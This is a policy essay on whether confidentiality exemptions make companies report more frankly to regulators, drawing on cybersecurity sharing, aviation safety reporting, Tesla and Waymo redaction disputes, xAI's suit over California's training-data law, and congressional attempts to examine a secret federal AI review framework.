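The law was in force throughout these years, so its protections can't explain why sharing rose sevenfold, fell by 93% in two years and then recovered. Two participants account for most of the swings. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022 because of "unspecified security concerns" about transferring data from its own system, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections. Without it, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

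The 93% fall is weak evidence against confidentiality, because most of it came from a government agency, which had no trade secrets to keep from the government. The number of participants from outside the federal government is better evidence, because one large contributor can't distort it. That number fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, although the law still promised them the same secrecy. The DHS Office of Inspector General attributed the fall partly to poor recruitment, but whatever the cause, a strong exemption wasn't enough to keep companies in the programme.

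Neither count measures how useful the information was, and a company with something important to report may prefer to call an official it trusts. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, through channels including email, written reports and meetings. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that policies and actions under the law had "positively contributed" to sharing. Sharing could have improved even as the number of participants fell, because the law may make a company's lawyers willing to approve sharing without giving anyone a reason to use a particular service.

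### When the protection disappeared

The lapse in autumn 2025 is a better test, because the protection itself was missing for six weeks. The Cipher Brief reported experts' warnings that sharing between companies and the federal government could drop by up to 80% without the law. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, who led the agency's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also says the effect appeared limited, but neither article gives figures.

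Andersen's remark is more credible than most official reassurances because his agency wanted Congress to renew the law, and a collapse in sharing would have helped its case. He credited the agency's reputation and its long-term tools for working with companies. But he also called the law "core and critical", and he worried about the longer conversations with suppliers that would follow the government shutdown.

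Six weeks may be too short for a company to rewrite its procedures. Senators had also introduced a bill that would retroactively protect companies that shared information during the shutdown, so a company that expected the bill to pass had less reason to stop sharing. Companies could also still rely on Exemption 4.

The lapse removed protection from liability and antitrust claims and limits on regulators' use of the information, as well as the restrictions on disclosure under FOIA, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). If sharing had collapsed, nobody could have said which loss was responsible. Since it apparently didn't, all these protections together, including the records exemption, seem to have mattered less over six weeks than the experts feared.

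Businesses still say they need the law's protections. In November 2026, 35 business associations told congressional leaders that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides, according to MeriTalk. Industry groups had warned in July that another lapse would undermine GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. This lobbying is good evidence that companies value the protections, but weaker evidence of how much they share because of them, since a company would want to keep free legal protection even if it didn't affect what the company shared.

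### Infrastructure owners who held back

In 2002, Congress made a similar offer to the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, banks and chemical plants. According to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006), if they voluntarily told the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in their facilities, the law exempted their submissions from FOIA and from state and local records laws, and restricted the use of the information in civil lawsuits. An official who knowingly leaked a submission could go to prison for up to a year. A company couldn't use the programme to hide data that another law required it to report.

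The office that ran the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme opened in February 2004 and received six submissions in its first three months, according to Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* (2004). Its manager said the slow start wasn't necessarily bad, because the office had worried about a flood of documents on the first day and now had time to adjust its procedures. By January 2006 it had received 289 submissions, roughly a dozen a month, and had trained about 760 officials to handle them.

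GAO found that many owners didn't know what the department wanted. Officials had not specified which weaknesses they needed to know about or what they would do with the information, and they had not yet used any submission to issue a warning. An advisory council told the government that companies might share more if it explained how it would use the information.

Owners also doubted the promise. No court had tested it, the department had missed three of its own deadlines for finishing the rules, and a company couldn't control which federal officials saw its submission. Some feared the government would use the information against them in a later legal or regulatory action. In 2007 testimony, GAO again described distrust of the department and fear of release as recurring barriers.

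Developers left out of the White House briefing in August have similar reasons to hesitate about the federal AI review. Publishing the review's rules might bring in more information than another promise of secrecy would.

The infrastructure programme did have some success. Officials investigating a cyber incident told GAO they had received important information that the owners would not have provided without the law's protection. In another case, state officials told the Federal Emergency Management Agency that they would not share certain information unless it could be protected. The agency asked them to submit it through the programme, and the information led to guidance on dam security. A state government presumably had less reason than a company to fear lawsuits or fines, so the dam case may be the closest any of these programmes came to testing the effect of secrecy alone.

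Both accounts come from officials, and two cases can't show how common such refusals were. In at least one cyber incident investigation, the National Security Agency found protected information valuable but said it had not changed the agency's conclusions.

### Pilots and the promise of leniency

Aviation has the most successful programme of this kind. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident similar to the one in which TWA Flight 514 crashed that December, but word of it stayed inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and hazards, including incidents in which nobody was hurt.

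According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, has since reported more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. These counts partly depend on the amount of flying. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the industry and not because people became less willing to report.

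NASA protects reporters by not keeping information that identifies them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. Staff then return the slip with the reporter's name on it, remove identifying details from the report and destroy the original. NASA states that the system has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

But NASA publishes much of what the reporters wrote. Anyone can search the public database, and people had done so more than 332,000 times between 2006 and the end of 2023. The staff had also sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. NASA's secrecy is much narrower than California's exemption for incident reports, which lets the state withhold the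 hazard as well as the name of the person who reported it.

The FAA adds an incentive that has little to do with secrecy. It will not fine a person for a violation or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

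This waiver matters when the FAA learns about a mistake from another source. Suppose a pilot strays into the wrong airspace and a controller reports her. NASA's secrecy can't help her, because the FAA already has her name, but the returned slip proves that she filed a report. Pilots therefore have a good reason to file a report after any mistake that somebody else might have noticed.

Reynard (1983), an early NASA paper on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, discusses the system's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive features together. The FAA offered both secrecy and a waiver of penalties nationwide, so the two million reports are evidence that the combination works but don't show how much each part contributed. If the FAA had offered only secrecy in some regions, the difference in reports would have shown how much the waiver added.

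The aviation comparison also fits some AI reports better than others. A pilot can decide to write to NASA without her airline's permission, and an engineer who warns California's Attorney General about a dangerous model is in much the same position. But a developer's quarterly summary of its internal use is a corporate document that lawyers can edit. The aviation record therefore gives California more reason to hide an engineer's name than to withhold a company's whole summary.

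### Secrecy without immunity

Some American states have offered companies secrecy, leniency or both to encourage them to check whether they are obeying environmental law. Secrecy comes from audit-privilege laws, which keep a company's internal audits out of court. Leniency comes from immunity laws, which waive or reduce penalties for violations that the company finds, reports and corrects.

Privilege and immunity give companies different reasons to act. Suppose a factory's auditor discovers a leaking chemical tank. If the law grants only privilege, the company can audit its tanks without creating evidence for a future plaintiff, but it gains nothing by telling the state about the leak and may still be fined. If the law grants only immunity, the company can avoid the fine by reporting the leak, but its neighbours may then read the report and sue. Privilege could therefore lead to more audits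 without the government learning about any more leaks.

A fair comparison would count audits and reports to the state separately. It would also account for how often each state inspects, because a company that expects an inspector to find a leak soon has a stronger reason to report it first. States with generous privilege laws may also inspect rarely, which would make privilege appear less effective than it is.

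A public-records exemption protects a developer less than privilege does, because plaintiffs and the Attorney General can still use the report against the developer. If developers keep reports short because they fear penalties, SB 53 has not removed that fear.

### Developers and government testers

AI developers have shared some very sensitive information with Britain under a limited promise of secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers non-public versions of their classifiers. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

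Section 41 of that Act exempts information the government obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. This probably protects a classifier's design. Like Exemption 4 in the United States, it does not generally cover what government testers discover themselves. The institute could try to withhold those findings under section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, or under section 24, which covers national security. Both sections require it to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure.

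The testers found vulnerabilities in the classifiers. The developers had accepted some risk that a public-interest test would decide whether those findings stayed secret. They may have considered the risk tiny, since few people would argue that the public needs a working jailbreak. Still, they did not insist on an exemption as broad as California's.

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with the American institute, now CAISI, even after it and the British institute published their test results in late 2024.

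A developer's continued cooperation after a report is published is better evidence that results don't need to be secret if the developer didn't control the text. A developer that can veto a draft doesn't risk an embarrassing result, but one that can only remove trade secrets does. If a tester published a harsh report over a developer's objections and the developer still submitted its next model, that would be strong evidence. Cooperation would be weak evidence if the developer had approved the report or the testers had softened it to protect their access.

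Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. If it feared publication, it should have been more willing to give the model to CAISI, which had stopped publishing by then. But American officials had cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June, and Anthropic might cooperate with CAISI to avoid a repeat. A difference between the two countries could therefore reflect that pressure rather than secrecy.

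Developers' cooperation with CAISI can also be compared before and after it stopped publishing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, before officials told it to stop publishing. If publication had been deterring developers, they should have offered more models or deeper access since then. But Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review at about the same time, so any increase could have come from the order.

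### When reporting is compulsory

A company that obeys the law will file a compulsory report whether or not the report is kept secret. Secrecy can affect only how much the company writes and how quickly. The number of reports is therefore a poor test of SB 53's exemption, though it is useful for judging voluntary schemes.

Congress has already moved towards mandatory reporting in cybersecurity. A little over six years after it passed the 2015 law, it evidently thought that strong protection for volunteers was not producing enough reports. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has issued the rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*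 (2026) reports that it planned at the time to finish in September 2026.

The new system will not isolate the effect of secrecy either, because the 2022 law requires the reports as well as exempting them from FOIA and restricting regulators' use of them. It could still show what a legal duty adds. If companies that had never volunteered anything began to send useful reports, their earlier silence would have been due more to the lack of a duty than to a lack of secrecy.

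In California, Cal OES must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. Even if the report gives the total number of incidents reported, that number alone won't show whether the exemption led developers to report more. A total of five could mean that only five incidents occurred, or that developers are hiding others.

### A fairer test

The most direct way to measure frankness is to compare a report with the evidence behind it. An auditor could read a developer's logs, list the ten most important facts about an incident, and count how many appear in the developer's report. If reports covered by an exemption contained seven of the ten on average, and comparable reports without one contained four, that would be good evidence that secrecy had made developers franker. If both contained four, California would do better to ask more specific questions than to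 promise secrecy.

Some of the reports needed to test this may soon exist. A developer that has signed the European code and also falls under SB 53 may have to report the same incident to the AI Office and to Cal OES. If someone requests the AI Office's copy, the office may have to consider whether an overriding public interest requires disclosure, while Cal OES can withhold its copy outright. If secrecy makes developers more frank, the developer should tell Cal OES more than it tells the AI Office in answer to the same question. Europe asks for much more detail, so a fair comparison would use only the questions that both ask. While both reports stayed secret, only officials could make this comparison, but they could publish the results without revealing any incident.

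The 2015 cybersecurity law could provide another test if Congress lets it lapse on 11 December. Agencies could count how many companies send them information each week, leaving out automated feeds so that one large contributor doesn't outweigh the rest. They could then ask companies that stop sharing which of the lost protections they had relied on.

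## How much of what is withheld is really secret?

A broad exemption does less harm if companies use it only for real secrets. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they do, because they can't read the withheld material. The best evidence comes from self-driving cars, where companies have sometimes dropped a confidentiality claim and let the public see what it covered.

### Why companies claim too much

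Marking a whole document confidential is cheaper than marking only the secrets in it. Suppose Harrow sends an agency a 60-page safety report. A lawyer can mark every page for $500, or spend $10,000 sorting through the report with the engineers to mark only the secrets. If there is a 5% chance that someone will challenge the blanket claim, and Harrow then has to do the sorting after all, marking everything costs $1,000 on average. Sorting first would save money only if people challenged more than 95% of such claims, or if, at the 5% rate, Harrow faced a fine of more than $180,000 whenever someone challenged an excessive one.

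Officials have little reason to challenge secrecy claims. They can be punished under the Trade Secrets Act for releasing a real secret, but they usually face no consequences for withholding too much unless the requester sues.

When a company properly claims that information is confidential, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps it secret until the agency's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a summary of a lawsuit over records about Tesla. The requester complained that NHTSA had often granted Tesla's claims the day before it had to produce the documents. The judge held that the delay neither made the documents public nor proved bad faith.

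Tesla's claims are partly boilerplate. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to protect everything the company had marked in a submission about eight crashes. In another letter, Tesla argued that release would cause "substantial competitive harm" because the submission "may reveal" how the company investigates incidents and runs customer service, and "may also include" information about a new feature, though Tesla could have checked whether it did. Stock wording gives an official little help in deciding whether release would cause harm, but it doesn't prove that the information is harmless.

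The law has also become more generous to companies. Under the *Argus* decision, whether information is confidential depends largely on how its owner treats it. Deepa Varadarajan's *Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA* (2021) argues that this test may cover even more than trade-secret law does in ordinary lawsuits. In those lawsuits, a company often sues a former employee, who knows the information and can argue that the whole industry knows it too. A FOIA requester can't easily make that argument because she has never seen the document she wants. Graves and Katyal's *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021) adds that some of the newer trade-secrecy claims concern information that isn't a trade secret.

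Varadarajan (2024) says in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that *Argus* has made it easier for companies to hide damaging information, but she sees promise in two later appeals court decisions that interpret Exemption 4 more narrowly.

### Waymo's permit application

In early 2021, the driverless-car company Waymo sent California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) its application for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. That October, someone requested the application under the California Public Records Act, and the DMV let Waymo choose what to black out.

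According to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, Waymo wanted to hide descriptions of crashes, how it would handle emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it wasn't supposed to go, and how well its cars could cope with San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills. The released copy even concealed some of the DMV's own questions. A follow-up question can reveal an earlier answer, but most of a regulator's questions are probably not a company's trade secrets.

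When the requester objected, Waymo agreed to release some of the text it had blacked out. It evidently didn't think those redactions were worth defending. The public would not have seen that text if the requester had accepted the first version. The DMV said it would release the rest unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued.

The judge sided with Waymo in February 2022. In Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), she called the company's chance of eventually winning "very high", relying on detailed declarations from Waymo that nobody contradicted. The DMV didn't oppose the injunction, and the anonymous requester never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described as a key factor in the outcome.

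Waymo may well have been right about the technical passages. But the injunction was preliminary, and the judge heard from only one side, which makes it hard to tell a valuable design from an ordinary emergency plan. The DMV had read the text but chose not to argue, and the requester would have had to hire a lawyer to argue about passages she hadn't seen.

### Tesla's crash reports

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and each report includes a short narrative of what happened. Tesla used to redact every narrative about its robotaxis as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox and its other rivals published theirs. In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its reports, which covered July 2025 to March 2026.

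Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises the narratives one by one. They fall into these groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| The Tesla and a dog collided | 1 |
| A tyre punctured and then hit a curb | 1 |

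The stationary objects were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. Tesla had argued that rivals could use its crash data to judge its progress, and a rival could learn from the summaries that the cars had trouble with small obstacles. But the summaries don't describe how the software works, and Tesla's competitors had been publishing the same kind of information about themselves. The reports were also up to ten months old by the time Tesla released them, so some may have lost any commercial value they had.

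The secrecy may even have hurt Tesla. Without the narratives, people could count its crashes but couldn't see that other drivers had caused many of them. Electrek, which often criticises the company, concluded that the release made Tesla's record look better.

The remote-operator crashes reflect less well on Tesla. A third happened in Houston in May 2026, when an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The crash did little damage, but it is relevant to whether remote control is a safe backup. Electrek also noticed a contradiction in a different report, where the car was coming to a stop in Tesla's narrative but reversing in another field. Readers can't catch such a contradiction when either entry is redacted.

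According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla still redacts 99.9% of the narratives in its crash reports on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance systems, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, though Electrek accepts that Tesla drivers probably use these systems for more miles than anyone else. Tesla also asked the Dutch to promise that its Full Self-Driving data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026).

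The Washington Post sued NHTSA for data on driver-assistance crashes. Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. In March 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled partly for Tesla and the agency. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* summarises the results:

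- **Tesla's crash narratives and version data:** NHTSA could withhold them.
- **Other manufacturers' data:** NHTSA had redacted these improperly. It could not justify the redactions just by pointing to the companies' requests for confidentiality and its own decisions to grant them.
- **The conditions in which Tesla designed its systems to operate:** NHTSA had not yet shown that disclosure would foreseeably cause harm.

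The judge held that the test was how Tesla treated its own information, so what the rest of the industry published didn't matter. Tesla's submission filled gaps in NHTSA's declaration. The agency had also "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, and the judge held that Tesla could reasonably rely on that practice. An agency can therefore strengthen later claims by approving weak ones for years.

Tesla's release of the robotaxi narratives two months later shows that a company can call a whole class of text confidential and then publish it without any obvious disaster. It doesn't prove the judge wrong, because those were different reports from the ones the judge ruled on.

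The ruling also gives AI developers a reason to publish less, because a lab that starts publishing its internal risk assessments may weaken its claim to keep later ones secret.

### Making companies justify their claims

In chemical regulation, Congress has tried to make companies do the first sorting of what is really secret. Since 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to justify many confidentiality claims when they make them. The Environmental Protection Agency must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Protection generally lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again.

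A similar rule would remove Harrow's reason for marking every page, because Harrow would have to spend the $10,000 either way. The agency would need staff who could judge the justifications, but there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so the workload should be manageable. California has no such rule for reports to Cal OES, so a developer doesn't even have to say which parts are secret.

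### xAI's suit over training data

A developer may have to prove its claim in court if it objects to a disclosure law itself. AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training datasets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the law in December 2025.

xAI made two main arguments. It said the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and force it to share valuable information without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. It also argued that making it publish the summary violated its right to free speech, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

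In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, since California wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the property claim too abstract, because xAI had to show that the information the law would make it disclose qualified as a trade secret. European judges had put a similar burden on the drug company PTC. Waymo, by contrast, had offered detailed declarations and faced no opponent.

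Bernal did not decide whether any of xAI's data are secret. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI might still identify, for example, an unusual data source that its rivals haven't found, but that would be a much stronger argument for protecting one line of the summary than for blocking the law.

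The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Outside groups filed briefs in late July 2026, and the court had not yet ruled. One of the law's supporters, the free-speech group Knight Institute, argued in a brief that the public needs more transparency about generative AI (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label. They filed a brief against xAI, so they are not neutral, but they make an important point: if the free-speech claim succeeds, other companies could use it to challenge SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer making that claim wouldn't necessarily have to show that the information was secret, because it could object to the state forcing it to publish even an ordinary fact.

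### What developers redact under SB 53

SB 53 should make over-claiming easier to spot in published documents, because developers have to describe and justify their redactions. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that developers have to update their frameworks at least once a year, so readers will be able to compare versions. But nobody seems to have published a count of how many frameworks and transparency reports from 2026 have redactions, or a summary of what the redactions cover and what reasons developers gave.

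Even a count of zero redactions wouldn't prove that developers had been open, because they write these documents knowing that the public will read them and can leave out an awkward fact instead of blacking it out. A redaction at least shows that a fuller version exists. If Harrow writes in its framework only that it "restricts access" to model weights, readers can't tell whether 20 people or 2,000 have access, or whether Harrow ever considered giving the number.

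A useful survey would therefore look for missing answers as well as redactions. It could list the subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover, such as danger thresholds and the risks of internal use, and record whether each framework contains anything on them specific enough for an outsider to check. It could then compare developers. If three labs published a figure and a fourth withheld it as a trade secret, the fourth might have a good reason, but someone should ask what it is. The survey would still miss everything that developers send to Cal OES in confidence.

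### What an expert can piece together

The best argument for withholding details that look dull is that an expert can combine them. In *Greenspan*, the requester argued that enthusiasts had already taken Teslas apart and published what they found. The judge replied that public information can make releasing a withheld document more damaging if a competitor can combine the two. Even confirming a rumour can help a competitor.

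The danger is easy to demonstrate for AI. Training a common type of model takes about six computing operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token (a fragment of text the model trains on):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Harrow redacts the size of its model but discloses that it trained on 20 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^26 operations. Dividing the operations by six times the tokens gives about 5 trillion parameters, which could help a rival estimate what the model costs to run. Harrow would therefore have a reason to redact the token count too, though most readers would think that overcautious.

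Electrek used the same technique on Tesla's reports. Tesla leaves some fields visible, including the city, month, speed and crash time. Electrek converted the times to local time and matched the reports to police and press accounts. By mid-October 2026, Electrek said it had identified nine fatal crashes that the public had known as ordinary accidents. Police described one of them, in Clute, Texas, as a possible medical episode. According to Tesla's report, driver assistance was on and the car was going 104 mph.

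So expert readers can work out what a company has withheld. But in this case they learned that a driver-assistance system had been running during fatal crashes, which the public has a strong interest in knowing. Readers' ability to infer information isn't enough to decide whether the government should protect it.

The argument also has no natural limit, since almost any fact might be useful when combined with another. Officials can restrain it by asking the company to name the other information and explain what a rival would learn from the combination. The agency's declaration in *Greenspan* came fairly close to this by sorting the withheld material into dozens of categories and linking each to a specific harm. Harrow could give such an explanation for the token count in one sentence, by writing out the formula, but it would have much more trouble explaining what a rival could work out from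 its safety staff's request for a delay.

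## Can legislators and the public tell whether the oversight works?

Even if developers withheld only real secrets, someone would still have to check what officials do with the reports they receive, because a regulator that ignored every warning could issue much the same annual statement as one that acted on all of them. Legislators are the obvious people to do this, since they write the rules and fund the staff, but most of them have less access than their position suggests.

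### What legislators can demand

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so an exemption that keeps CAISI's test results from a journalist doesn't, by itself, keep them from a congressional committee. But the Justice Department has long read this rule as covering only the House, the Senate and their committees. On that reading, a member who writes on her own behalf has roughly the same rights as any other requester. The D.C. Circuit doubted this distinction in 1979, since every member shares in Congress's responsibilities, but agencies still apply it.

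A committee can also issue a subpoena, which a single senator cannot. Members in the minority have one other tool, a 1928 law that requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House oversight committee or any five of its Senate counterpart. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. In 2020, the D.C. Circuit allowed a group of House Democrats to sue under the law, but they later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling.

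Even with a subpoena, Congress can wait years for information. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after President Trump had left office. If a committee waited that long for CAISI's results, they would describe models that were no longer in use.

Legislators who see secret papers may be unable to tell voters about them. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain what he meant. The public found out in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. A committee briefed confidentially on the AI review might get the review's faults fixed, but voters would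 have to trust that it had.

California's legislators have less to rely on, because SB 53 permits officials to share incident reports with them but doesn't require it. In its summary of the law, the law firm Goodwin writes that developers may redact the internal-use summaries they send to Cal OES, which could keep some information even from that agency. But the law's redaction rule refers to documents that developers publish, so Goodwin may be reading it too broadly.

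### Six senators who asked

Six senators wrote to the administration in the summer of 2026 without a committee's backing. Budd, a Republican, wrote first, on 26 June, asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, about the reported halt to CAISI's publications. He cited the Wall Street Journal, so he seems to have learned of the halt from a newspaper even though he belongs to the president's party. He supported the administration's security aims and asked only that officials let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers test models and that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe ones.

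Five Democrats followed on 3 August: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. In their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) posted, they gave six senior officials 30 days to answer nine sets of questions. The main ones asked:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and when they will lift a restriction
- which agencies and officials make those decisions, and under what legal authority
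- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can see the case against its model, offer technical evidence and appeal
- how officials record the changes to a model that they ask a developer to make, including informal requests

The question about informal requests may matter most to anyone hoping to use FOIA later. If an official tells a lab by phone to remove a feature and nobody writes it down, a requester has no document to ask for.

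The senators also argued, on constitutional grounds, that the Commerce Department owed Congress a full account because it had used export-control powers delegated by Congress to suspend Anthropic's models. They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, and wanted any appeal process to protect companies' confidential information.

Senator Warner is the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), and someone in that post normally gets briefings on classified programmes. He may have been briefed on the AI review, but he still signed a letter asking who made the decisions.

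The White House briefed companies on the framework the day after the senators wrote. The senators' deadline passed in early September, and neither side appears to have published a reply. Officials could have answered privately, but TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* described Congress that month as "also in the dark". On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced the document. There is no public sign that officials answered Budd either, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

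Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. From January, they can subpoena answers to the questions Democrats asked by letter in August, though the administration can resist by claiming executive privilege.

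Democrats haven't agreed on which legislators should ask whether the oversight works. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A single panel could read the framework, CAISI's results and GOLD EAGLE's terms together. If three committees each received only one of these, they might all miss that CAISI was worried about a model the framework exempted.

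### A state senator's account of the harm

Josh Becker, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the California Senate, has given the most detailed account of how federal secrecy harms a legislature. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), his sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, describes three harms.

The first concerns SB 813, the certification bill, which legislators had turned into a plan for a state AI commission and voluntary checks by independent organisations. Those organisations could set standards on cybersecurity, model autonomy and the theft of models. The federal framework reportedly covers some of the same ground. Becker says legislators couldn't decide whether to copy the federal rules, add to them or depart from them, because no legislator is allowed to read the framework.

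This is his most convincing complaint. If federal testers already check thoroughly whether a model can break into networks, a state programme could spend its money on something else. Without the framework, California may duplicate the federal tests or leave a gap that each government thinks the other has filled.

The lawsuit came too late to help with the votes Becker mentions. He signed on 30 August and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, but California's constitution stops the Legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. His other argument, that the state would need the framework when it put any new law into effect, still holds.

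His second complaint is about preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. But Becker says that federal officials have reportedly claimed state AI laws may be preempted, and that the Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit over another state's AI law. A voluntary framework probably couldn't override a state statute by itself, since preemption normally requires a federal statute or a binding regulation. Still, a careful lawyer would want to read the framework before assuring legislators of that.

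Third, Becker chairs a committee that is supposed to understand and explain the state's technology economy. After the June suspension of Anthropic's models, constituents and colleagues asked him whether it could happen again and what criteria would apply, and he couldn't fully answer. He might not find the answers in the framework either, because officials used export-control powers in June.

Becker contrasts the federal secrecy with SB 813, whose drafts, hearings, amendments and votes were all public. As an example of why that helped, he says consumer advocates opposed a liability provision, legislators removed it in public, and the advocates dropped their opposition. The comparison is fair for rules, since anyone can read SB 53's as well, but not for results, because Becker has no right to read the incident reports that developers send to his own state.

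### The experts who couldn't check Boeing's fix

A legislator who obtained CAISI's test results would probably need an engineer to explain them. Outside experts can do this only if they can see the evidence, and a dispute over an airliner shows how Exemption 4 can keep the evidence from them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model, then let it fly again in November 2020. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind that decision under FOIA so that independent engineers could judge whether Boeing's changes had made the aircraft safe. The FAA withheld much of the technical material Boeing had supplied.

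In *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023), Flyers Rights argued that Boeing couldn't have expected secrecy because officials had publicly promised a transparent process. The D.C. Circuit held that such general statements didn't amount to a promise to publish Boeing's technical papers, and the papers stayed secret. Similarly, if CAISI's director promised Congress that the agency would be open about testing, that probably wouldn't help an AI expert obtain a developer's evidence.

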